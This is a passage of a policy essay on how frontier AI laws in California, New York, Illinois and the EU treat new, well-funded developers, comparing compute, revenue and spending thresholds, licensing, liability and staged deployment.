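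New York and Illinois adopted the same two thresholds. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers can already register. Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day as the RAISE Act.

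The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*. The European Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute this way if it judges the model equally capable. Lighter duties on documentation and copyright start at about 10²³ operations. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level of compute when the Commission issued its guidelines, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

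| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Compute line | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Revenue line for further duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Varies with severity |

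The EU gives providers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. So for now, a newcomer's first model has to meet rules that an established company's older models do not yet have to meet.

Engineers often estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token (a word or piece of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. With 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the EU line at about 110 billion parameters and the American line at about 1.1 trillion. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a very large model can still fall below both lines.

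### A start-up with money and no revenue

A hypothetical start-up has raised $3 billion and sold nothing. Training its first model will take 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company starts training on 1 March 2027 and releases the model in America and Europe on 1 September. Its annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2028.

| Date | What the three states require | What the EU requires |
|---|---|---|
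| Training starts, 1 March 2027 | Incident reports and honest statements about catastrophic risk, plus whistleblower protection in California and Illinois | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the line |
| Release, 1 September 2027 | A basic transparency report | Risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, security and incident reports |
| 1 January 2029 | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, plus registration in New York and Illinois | Nothing new |
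| 1 April 2029 | Annual independent audits in Illinois | Nothing new |

The revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois leave this start-up free to release a frontier model without publishing a safety framework. The gap lasts 16 months in this example, and it would last indefinitely if the company's revenue stayed below the threshold. Part of the delay arises because the tests count only the previous calendar year's revenue. Even if the company took in $500 million by March 2028, it wouldn't count as large until January 2029.

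The basic transparency report has seven items: the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A company can supply all of these without running any safety tests, and it may publish the report on the day of release. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. For example, theft of the model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury.

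The acts do little to enforce these lighter duties. All three reserve their main civil penalties for large developers, so a start-up that never posts its transparency report faces no fine under any of them. California's act does let employees who monitor serious risks sue a developer of any size that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and the court can make the developer pay their legal fees.

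A large company entering frontier AI can meet the revenue test from the start, because its affiliates' revenue counts. Meta would need a framework from its first frontier model, even if that model earned nothing. An investor with a small stake in a start-up would normally not count as an affiliate, since the acts define affiliates by control. The revenue test is therefore most likely to exempt independent start-ups, which are also the newcomers a regulator is likely to know least about.

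California's legislators may not have considered that a start-up with billions in investment can be at the frontier and have no revenue. Their findings say the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also acknowledge that smaller companies' models may need further legislation. The act requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, so that "large" covers "well-resourced frontier developers". A company like Safe Superintelligence fits that description but could fall outside the current definition.

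New York legislators first passed a version of their act that would have worked better for this case. It covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Our invented start-up would probably have crossed that line before releasing its model. The amended act replaced the spending test with a revenue test, though it also lets the state's new AI office consider further reporting rules. The office might use that power to ask newcomers to report more, but extending the whole framework duty to them would probably invite a legal challenge.

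### What the European code asks of newcomers

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's rules by signing a code of practice. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model, assign responsibility for risks, and keep their safety records for at least ten years. They must report within two days any incident that affects critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

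The start-up would have to give these documents to the regulator, but it might not have to publish them. The code calls for public summaries only when they are needed to reduce risks, and it waives them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. In the example, European officials should see the start-up's safety framework when its model comes out, but no law guarantees that the public will.

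Similarity can also exempt a developer from outside testing. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires independent evaluators to test a model unless the developer can show either that its model is similarly safe to one that has already complied with the code, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator.

The similarity exemption is reasonable for a minor update, but it helps established companies most, because they can compare a new model with their own previous one, whose safeguards and test results they know in full. A newcomer would have to compare its first model with another company's, which it may know only from the outside. Even a close match on benchmarks is weak evidence that the newcomer could handle an emergency. The other exemption worries me more for start-ups than for established companies, because start-ups may have few contacts among evaluators and little reason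 to search hard.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides for simplified compliance by small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups. Under the EU's usual definition, a medium-sized company has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A start-up with 100 employees, no sales and $3 billion in the bank could therefore qualify. For frontier AI, a limit on total funding would better identify the companies that need simplified compliance.

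The Act also has a gap before release. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the Act applies to a company only if it places a model on the EU market. A developer that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally could argue that it has no obligations to the Commission.

### Why compute is a weakening signal

Regulators chose training compute because it used to predict what a model could do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that developers made models more capable mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Larger runs gave fairly predictable improvements, but they needed scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so a regulator could watch a few rich companies and largely ignore everyone else.

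Caputo argues that this link is breaking. Leading models had already used about 15 trillion of the world's estimated 300 trillion tokens for training, and several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs. Developers turned to "reasoning" models, which improve their answers by computing for longer after the user asks a question. This extra computing does not count toward a training threshold. If companies can reach the frontier in more ways, regulators will have more of them to watch, and those companies will have less in common.

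The EU's power to designate models below the threshold is particularly hard to use on unknown developers. Caputo suspects that the Commission has been relying on a short list of known companies. It can easily check each new model from OpenAI, but it can't designate a model from a start-up it has never heard of.

The threshold also covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ operations within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold. Caputo was right that the threshold would stop marking the frontier, but large training runs did not stop. A model above 10²⁵ may now be quite ordinary, and a smaller one may be more dangerous than its compute suggests.

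A developer can build a strong model and stay below the thresholds through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer then benefits from computing that someone else paid for. Thinking Machines did something similar when it refined Inkling with data from Kimi K2.5. Constantin reports that Meta has published a distilled model with 30 billion parameters while keeping its flagship closed. By the rule of thumb, training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the EU threshold and under 3% of the American one.

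A new entrant can also start from open weights and train them further. In New York, companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that retrains such a model is harder to classify. The New York and California definitions refer to computing that the company itself has used or intends to use, so a start-up that adds a little training to someone else's very large model probably stays outside the rules.

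In the EU, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't know or estimate the original compute of a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

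Whether a start-up that modifies an existing model counts as a new provider can depend, oddly, on whether it knows how much compute was used to train the original. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the start-up adds 5 × 10²⁴. If the start-up knows the original figure, its limit is a third of that, 10²⁵, and it is not a new provider. If it doesn't know, its limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and it is a new provider. The Commission expected few modifications to reach a third of the original compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). But a small amount of further training can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

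Distilled and modified models usually trail the best ones, so a company that relies on them may never lead the field. But it could still reach capabilities that worried regulators when the leaders reached them a year earlier.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies, rather than regulating individual models. The rules would apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their products change too quickly for a regulator to write rules for each one.

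Much of their argument is that training compute is hard to define. Developers often restart a failed run from an earlier point, and it is unclear whether the wasted computing should count. It is also unclear whether to count the computing used to produce artificial training data, or the learning a model does after release. Each state could answer differently, and a company could choose the counting method that keeps it just under the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training runs to catch this, which would not make anyone safer.

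OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, but it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a trigger based on dangerous capabilities would come too late, although it sounds more direct. Researchers still disagree about which behaviours are dangerous and how to measure them, and such behaviours are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main purpose of regulation at this stage is to help the government learn about risks before they are obvious.

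Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach of regulating companies based on their spending suits newcomers like Safe Superintelligence, which spend heavily for years before they release anything. It would also let a regulator look at risks that have little to do with any particular model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. But it would miss entrants that spend little, such as Arcee, which spent about $20 million on its model. A company that distils a stronger model might spend even less. A spending test could also cover a large company that spends billions on AI for advertising or driverless cars but has no frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably accept missing the low-spending entrants, because they want to concentrate on the five to ten American companies at the frontier, but a regulator worried about newcomers should be less willing to.

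### When each trigger becomes visible

| Trigger | When a regulator can observe it | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the company's plans and its orders for computing | Distil a stronger model, start from open weights, or stop just below the line |
| Spending on research or computing | Before training, from budgets and contracts; otherwise after the year's accounts | Split the spending among companies, or build cheaply |
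| Revenue | After the end of the year | Give the model away, or delay sales |
| Measured capability | Late in training or after it | Run few tests, or run them badly |
| Number of users | After release | Publish the weights, so that nobody can count the users |

Only thresholds based on compute or spending can alert a regulator before a developer's first model exists. Revenue and user numbers are better for adding duties later, as more people come to depend on the company. Capability matters most for safety, but a newcomer with a weak testing team may not know what its own model can do.

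Whether a developer must exceed all of a law's thresholds or just one matters as much as which thresholds the law uses. The three states require a safety framework only from developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer under either one is exempt. A different bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. This second design would cover newcomers better, although it would still miss a cheap distilled model.

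### Small-firm exemptions and early notice

One reason to exempt small firms is that compliance would take a larger share of their budgets. If a safety framework and outside tests cost $5 million, an invented figure, they would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million model but 25% to the cost of Arcee's. The 1962 drug rules likewise burdened small companies most. Exemptions also save the regulator's time. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a government with few technical experts will do its job badly if it has to watch too many companies.

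These are good reasons to exempt companies with small budgets, but not companies with small revenues. A start-up that can pay for a 10²⁶-operation training run can also afford to write a safety framework, since even a company as small as Magic wrote one.

A regulator has reason to ask a new company for information sooner, because it needs more time to judge a company with no record. Newness isn't much of a reason to set a higher safety standard, since a company's age predicts its safety so poorly. The current American rules instead require the most information from the companies that regulators already know best.

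The simplest remedy is a duty to notify the regulator before training. The EU already has a version of this. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or expecting to meet it, and developers can usually predict this because they reserve computing power in advance, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. New York and Illinois require companies to register before developing a frontier model, but only if they are already large. Registrants must provide names, addresses, owners and contacts, but the acts don't require any safety information.

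In the example, notice at the start of training would give American regulators six months before release. They could use the time to interview the safety staff, arrange independent tests and check the company's security before there are finished weights to steal. The notice would also start a track record. If the start-up wrote in March that it would keep its weights private and let outsiders test the model, regulators could check in September whether it had.

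A useful notice could be short. It might list the planned compute and release date, the person in charge of safety, whether the company will publish the weights, and any models it is building on. Disclosing those models would reveal some distillation. The regulator would have to keep the notice confidential, because competitors would want to know when a rival is training a new model.

Companies might not report honestly, so the regulator would need a way to check. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had a second threshold, for data centres that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a centre would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Data centres are hard to hide, and their owners could confirm which customers had reserved that much capacity.

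A notice requirement would not let a regulator stop a dangerous training run, and it would miss companies that stay below the threshold. Notices would also be useless if the regulator didn't act on them. American trucking regulators learn of every new firm when it registers, but they are far behind on their audits. An AI regulator would have far fewer new firms, but it would need staff who could visit each one before its first release.

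## Should a new entrant need a licence?

If a new developer only had to notify the regulator before training, the regulator would learn that the company exists but could not stop it, even if its answers to the regulator's questions were alarming. A licence requirement would give the regulator that power, because the company would need approval before training or releasing its model. This is a heavy burden for a company that has done nothing wrong, and whether it is justified depends on how much the regulator can find out before deciding.

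### Registration, licences and approvals

Registration is the mildest option. A company states who it is and what it plans to build, and the regulator can't turn it away. The regulator can still punish a company for operating unregistered, without having to prove that the company's model is dangerous.

With an organizational licence, the regulator can refuse a company whose staff, security or plans look inadequate. A licensed company can change its models as often as it likes, which suits software, but the regulator has to decide whether to license the company before seeing a model. With product approval, the regulator judges each model on test results, so it can admit a company it knows little about. But it has to repeat the review for every model and decide how much a developer can change a model before it counts as new.

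The strictest option is to require approval of both the developer and its model, as aviation does for airlines and aircraft. The FAA had approved the design of the DC-9 that ValuJet was flying when it crashed, but only a check on the airline could have caught how poorly it supervised its contractor. An AI developer's model could likewise pass every test, and the developer could then ignore reports of misuse or let a thief copy the weights.

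| | What the regulator can refuse | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Nothing | Any danger the company doesn't mention |
| Organizational licence | A company with weak staff, security or plans | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
| Product approval | A model that fails its tests | A company that can't cope after release |
| Both | Either | Dangers that neither testers nor inspectors think to look for |

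### Salvador's scheme for approving models

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out in detail how product approval could work for frontier AI. The scheme borrows from type certification, the process by which the FAA approves a new aircraft design.

A developer planning a model above a high compute threshold would first apply for a training authorization. The application would describe the model, give a timetable and estimate how the model's capabilities will grow during training. The regulator would verify the safety and security measures it and the developer had agreed on.

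While monitoring the training, the regulator would work with the developer to write a "certification basis", a list of requirements that the model must meet before release. The developer would plan an experiment for each requirement. To test whether the model helps novices make a dangerous virus, for example, the experiment might compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating the conditions of release and how to keep the model safe afterwards.

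The capability estimate would be especially useful with a newcomer. Salvador recommends measuring a model's capabilities at checkpoints during training to see how predictable its progress is. A company whose half-trained model is already far stronger than it forecast doesn't understand what it is building, and the regulator would learn this months before release. Newcomers might forecast worse than established labs because they have fewer earlier models to extrapolate from, and the regulator should want to know about that weakness.

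Salvador defends the choice of model by noting that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. In January 2025, 67 people died in a collision over Washington. The earlier figure also excludes the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed because of a flaw in a design the FAA had certified. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, which had been building airliners for decades. An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a leading lab if it relied on the lab's long record instead of doing its own checks.

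### The federal bills of late 2026

Three serious frontier AI bills are now before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

The MONITOR Act is the closest to Salvador's scheme. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. As they describe it, the licence is for the model, so a company would not have to qualify as an organization first.

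The SAFE AI Act comes closer to checking the company. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November that includes safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the later discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. These checks would be appropriate for a developer like Safe Superintelligence, which may have powerful models long before it has customers.

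| | Who tests the models | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The developer has no approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The model falls short of government standards, or the Commerce Secretary blocks it |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organizations | The government finds the model dangerous, though there are no binding federal safety standards |

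An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have helped regulators deal with well-funded start-ups that have no sales. It sorted developers into tiers by how much they and their affiliates had spent on AI development over 36 months (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, although the government could issue emergency orders almost immediately. xAI released its first model eight months after its founding, so a company that doesn't exist yet could release a model before the evaluators are in place. It is also uncertain whether the bills will become law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and want to act on AI, but the White House may be unreceptive, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

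In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that the government might be able to block training or releases, and that a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. These proposals go well beyond Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which relied more on published reports and independent evaluators.

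The plan's waiting period would mostly slow the companies with the strongest models, since a start-up training its first model has no earlier model of its own to wait for. But the audits and resident evaluators would take up staff time that a small company can less easily spare.

### What a company can show without a record

An organizational licence should start with approval of the individuals who run the company. Since 2016, British regulators have had to approve a bank's senior managers individually, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. An AI regulator could approve the chief executive and the heads of safety and security, and keep a record on each that carries over to their next company. That would make it harder for AI founders to escape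 a bad record by starting a new firm, as some trucking operators do.

The regulator should ask whether a new entrant's safety managers have run safety tests on a powerful model, managed a serious incident or held back a product. Experience building a famous model is not enough, as xAI's history suggests. But if the regulator accepted only people who had done safety work at a frontier lab, new entrants would have to recruit nearly all their safety managers from competitors. The regulator should therefore also accept experience in fields such as aviation safety, biosecurity and computer security, at least for part of the team.

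Security is easier to test directly. The inspector could hire professional attackers to try to steal a dummy file as large as the weights will be. The level of protection should depend on how dangerous the model is likely to be. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of security for model weights, from stopping amateurs to resisting the most capable states. A start-up probably can't reach the highest level, and neither can most established labs, so the regulator might have to limit what either may train.

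An independent safety function is a team that can stop a release without the approval of the people who want to launch it. Its head should report to the board, and nobody on it should earn a bonus for launching on time. A company with 40 employees may not be able to afford a large team, but it could give a veto to one senior employee and hire outside testers. The licence could also require the company to tell the regulator within days if that employee leaves or loses the veto, since a safety function can stop working when the people who defend it leave.

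To report incidents, the company needs to know what counts as one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after it passed, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. A newcomer with no lawyers in Washington will find vague terms hardest to interpret, so the regulator should publish worked examples. It could then test the company's staff with a few invented incidents to see which they report and how quickly.

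The company also needs a plan for its own collapse. In an ordinary bankruptcy, a court-appointed trustee tries to raise as much money as possible for the creditors, and a frontier model's weights could be the most valuable thing the company owns. When the DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, the genetic data of about 15 million customers became part of the sale. After months of public alarm over who might get the data, a non-profit led by the company's founder bought the business for $305 million. The danger from a sale of model weights would extend to people who had never dealt with the company.

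A winding-down plan could therefore name an approved organization to take custody of the weights, bar any sale without the regulator's consent and set aside money for the work. The sum need not be large. Employing ten people at $500,000 a year each to guard the weights and shut down the service over six months would cost $2.5 million. The company would have to put the money in a separate account that its creditors can't touch. These measures don't work once the company has published the weights, so it would need separate permission before publishing them.

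### Why the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough

One alternative to licensing is to let companies do as they like and make them pay for any harm. The SAFE AI Act includes strong liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem.

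Suppose a company spends x on safety, and p(x) is the probability of an accident that does harm h. Society is best off when the company minimizes the total cost

x + p(x) × h

A company that can lose only its assets, w, will instead minimize

x + p(x) × min(h, w)

If a company's wealth is less than the harm an accident would cause, it won't pay for all of the harm, so it spends too little on safety. Suppose $20 million of testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The testing is worth buying because it prevents $100 million of expected harm.

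| Company's assets | Expected liability it avoids by testing | Does the testing pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $5 million | No |
| $2 billion | $20 million | It breaks even |
| $7 billion | $70 million | Yes |

These figures are invented, and real founders also care about their reputations and about other people. The example still shows why liability could deter Google fairly well but a small start-up poorly. A developer's wealth matters more here than how new it is, so Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $7 billion, would have a good reason to test. Even the richest developer couldn't pay for all the harm from a catastrophe that does trillions of dollars of damage, so liability would deter it too little as well.

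Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer can see how careful the company is. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $200 million without the testing and $100 million with it, so even the poorest company would choose to test. But Shavell showed that insurance may make matters worse if the insurer can't observe the company's care, because the company then pays the same premium whether it is careful or not. AI insurers have few past accidents from which to estimate risk and would probably cap their cover far below the cost of a catastrophe. A licence could reasonably require insurance against harms that insurers can price, such as deleted files and stolen data.

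The regulator could instead require new developers to hold substantial assets. Shavell warned that this can exclude companies whose work is worth more to society than the harm they risk. A better option might be a shared fund, like the one for American nuclear plants. Each plant carries $500 million of its own insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the plants contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. A similar fund would give established AI developers a financial reason to watch a reckless newcomer. They would also want a say in who joins, and could use it to keep competitors out.

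### Missing tests, paperwork and flight abroad

A fair objection to licensing is that regulators don't know what to test. Salvador counts this among the main difficulties, since someone has to write a complete list of requirements and devise a reliable experiment for each. But a test can be useful without proving a model safe. If novices using the model do much better at planning a biological attack, the regulator can refuse a licence, even though a pass would have proved little. The checks on security and closure plans don't depend on model tests. The public may still take a licence as a guarantee of safety, so the regulator should publish what it checked and what it could not.

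Paperwork could also replace safety work. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had recently completed a safety case, a long document arguing that the aircraft was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that they had treated it largely as a formality because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Established AI developers could make the same assumption, while a newcomer could pay consultants to write the documents. An inspector can reduce the problem by keeping the required documents short and spending the time saved on drills, interviews and raw test logs.

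Developers might also move to a country that doesn't require a licence. A regulator can discourage this by requiring a licence for sales in its own market, wherever the developer is based, as the FDA does with foreign drugs. A company with mostly American customers would then gain little by moving. But this doesn't work for open-weight models, and an expensive licence could speed up the shift to Chinese ones. A licence would still reduce the risk from the developers it covers. Governments would have to cooperate to reach the others, and Amodei's plan includes coordination on safety with China.

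### Would a licence protect the incumbents?

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on frontier AI on one day around the start of December. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, called the plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regulatory capture. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September Sacks had already portrayed the alarm about AI as a ploy by the major companies.

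Other commentators share this suspicion. Doescher argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (2026) that Anthropic needs to keep its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. Carney thinks "capture" is the wrong word in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), because the rules came from the big companies in the first place. Noah wants regulation in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), but doesn't trust Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

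Licensing could favour established companies even if every executive who supports it is sincere. If a start-up spends $50 million a month, a six-month wait for a licence would cost it $300 million, while its established competitors go on selling their existing models. Carpenter's model of drug approval also suggests that an honest regulator will take longer over companies it doesn't know. Some proposals exempt developers with low revenue to spare small companies, but Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that start-ups dispute whether these exemptions free them from the burden.

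Still, a company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good. Many groups that sell no AI also want binding rules. ARI, an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the Senate for mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies (ARI, 2026). Strict rules also aren't always in the companies' interests. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop. Sacks worries about rules that are too hard for newcomers to meet, but incumbents could also benefit from lax rules for themselves.

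A licensing system could lose the benefits that entrants bring. Entrants can lower prices and give customers an alternative if an established company becomes careless. They may also raise standards. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic attracts recruits through its safety practices and competitors then copy those practices. He is describing his own company, and the effect is hard to measure. But Anthropic published the first safety framework within months of entering the market. A licence that required several years of safe releases would have excluded Anthropic, which now has the best grade on the Future of Life Institute's index.

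More developers also mean more chances of a disaster. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing one in a given year (this figure is also invented), the chance that at least one does is about 5% with five developers and 14% with 15. Competition can limit ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, because customers can leave a careless company for a careful one. But the risk of an epidemic depends mostly on the least careful developer, and careful competitors can't offset the danger it creates. The case for admitting newcomers freely is therefore strong for weak models but much less so for models that could help cause a catastrophe.

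### Keeping the door open

Governments can reduce the advantage that a licence gives incumbents. A public test facility would let a start-up use secure computers and expert testers without building its own laboratory or showing its model to a competitor. The regulator could also charge fees in proportion to development spending. At a rate of 0.1%, Arcee would have paid $20,000 for its $20 million model, while a company spending $3 billion would pay $3 million.

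A deadline protects applicants from endless delay, but missing it shouldn't result in automatic approval. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the clock each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar weakness in a 2026 framework for AI. Developers could release a model if the government's evaluators hadn't finished in time, so the rule's protection would depend on the agency's staffing. A late regulator should have to refund the fee and explain the delay in public, and the applicant should be able to ask a court to order a decision.

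Special conditions should also expire. Any limit on what a newcomer may do could lapse on a fixed date unless the regulator gives written reasons for renewing it. The date should not be too early, because new banks were most fragile just after their three-year probation ended.

Competitors should have no say in whether the market needs another developer. Many American states require a "certificate of need" before anyone opens a new hospital, and existing hospitals can often object. A 1974 federal law encouraged these rules to control costs, but Congress repealed it in the 1980s. An AI regulator could accept evidence of danger from anyone, including competitors, without considering whether the new company would take their customers.

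None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. This protects the public if the federal rules turn out to be weak, but newcomers may have to deal with several regulators. Supporters of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform rules instead of "a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). States could reduce the work for newcomers by accepting the same application documents and test results as the federal government, even if they set stricter standards.

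### The same standard with different proof

A regulator could write special rules for newcomers, or hold all developers to one standard and accept different kinds of evidence that they meet it. Special rules are simple and leave less room for officials to favor the companies they know. But a developer's age is a poor guide to its safety. A newcomer might avoid the special rules by buying an older firm, and an established lab might face lighter checks just as it trains its most dangerous model.

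With one standard, both kinds of company have to show the same things.

| Requirement | Proof from an established developer | Proof from a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can stop a release | Records of launches that they delayed or cancelled | A surprise drill, and a veto that managers can't remove on their own |
| The company can withdraw a model | Logs from a real withdrawal | A timed rehearsal |
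| The company reports bad news | Past incident reports, compared with what outsiders found | Raw test logs that inspectors can read from the first day |
| Victims can get compensation | Audited accounts | Insurance, or money in a separate account |

A newcomer's evidence of safety is generally weaker, because a rehearsal can't show what managers would do under commercial pressure. The regulator would therefore need to visit newcomers more often at first. It could fix the number of extra visits in advance to limit officials' discretion, and keep the same safety standard for everyone.

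Lawmakers could undermine a licensing requirement by exempting companies already in business, as they often do when they introduce a licence. In frontier AI, this practice, known as grandfathering, would exempt the developers with the most capable models and the most users. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had to apply on the same day as the start-ups, it would be much harder to accuse them of supporting a licence just to keep competitors out.

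## How could staged deployment let a new entrant earn trust?

Even a licensed newcomer will have proved itself mostly in rehearsals. Staged deployment can give it real experience while few people are exposed to the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all limited access to new models in 2026, so regulators have some examples to learn from.

### The limited releases of 2026

Developers have held models back before. In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared people would use it for disinformation and spam, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, to users it chose itself. It began with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 more organizations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to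 more partners*. Companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software had priority, so that they could fix their code before attackers got similar tools (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

Anthropic has never opened the Mythos models to everyone. On 9 June it instead released Claude Fable 5 to the public, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards.

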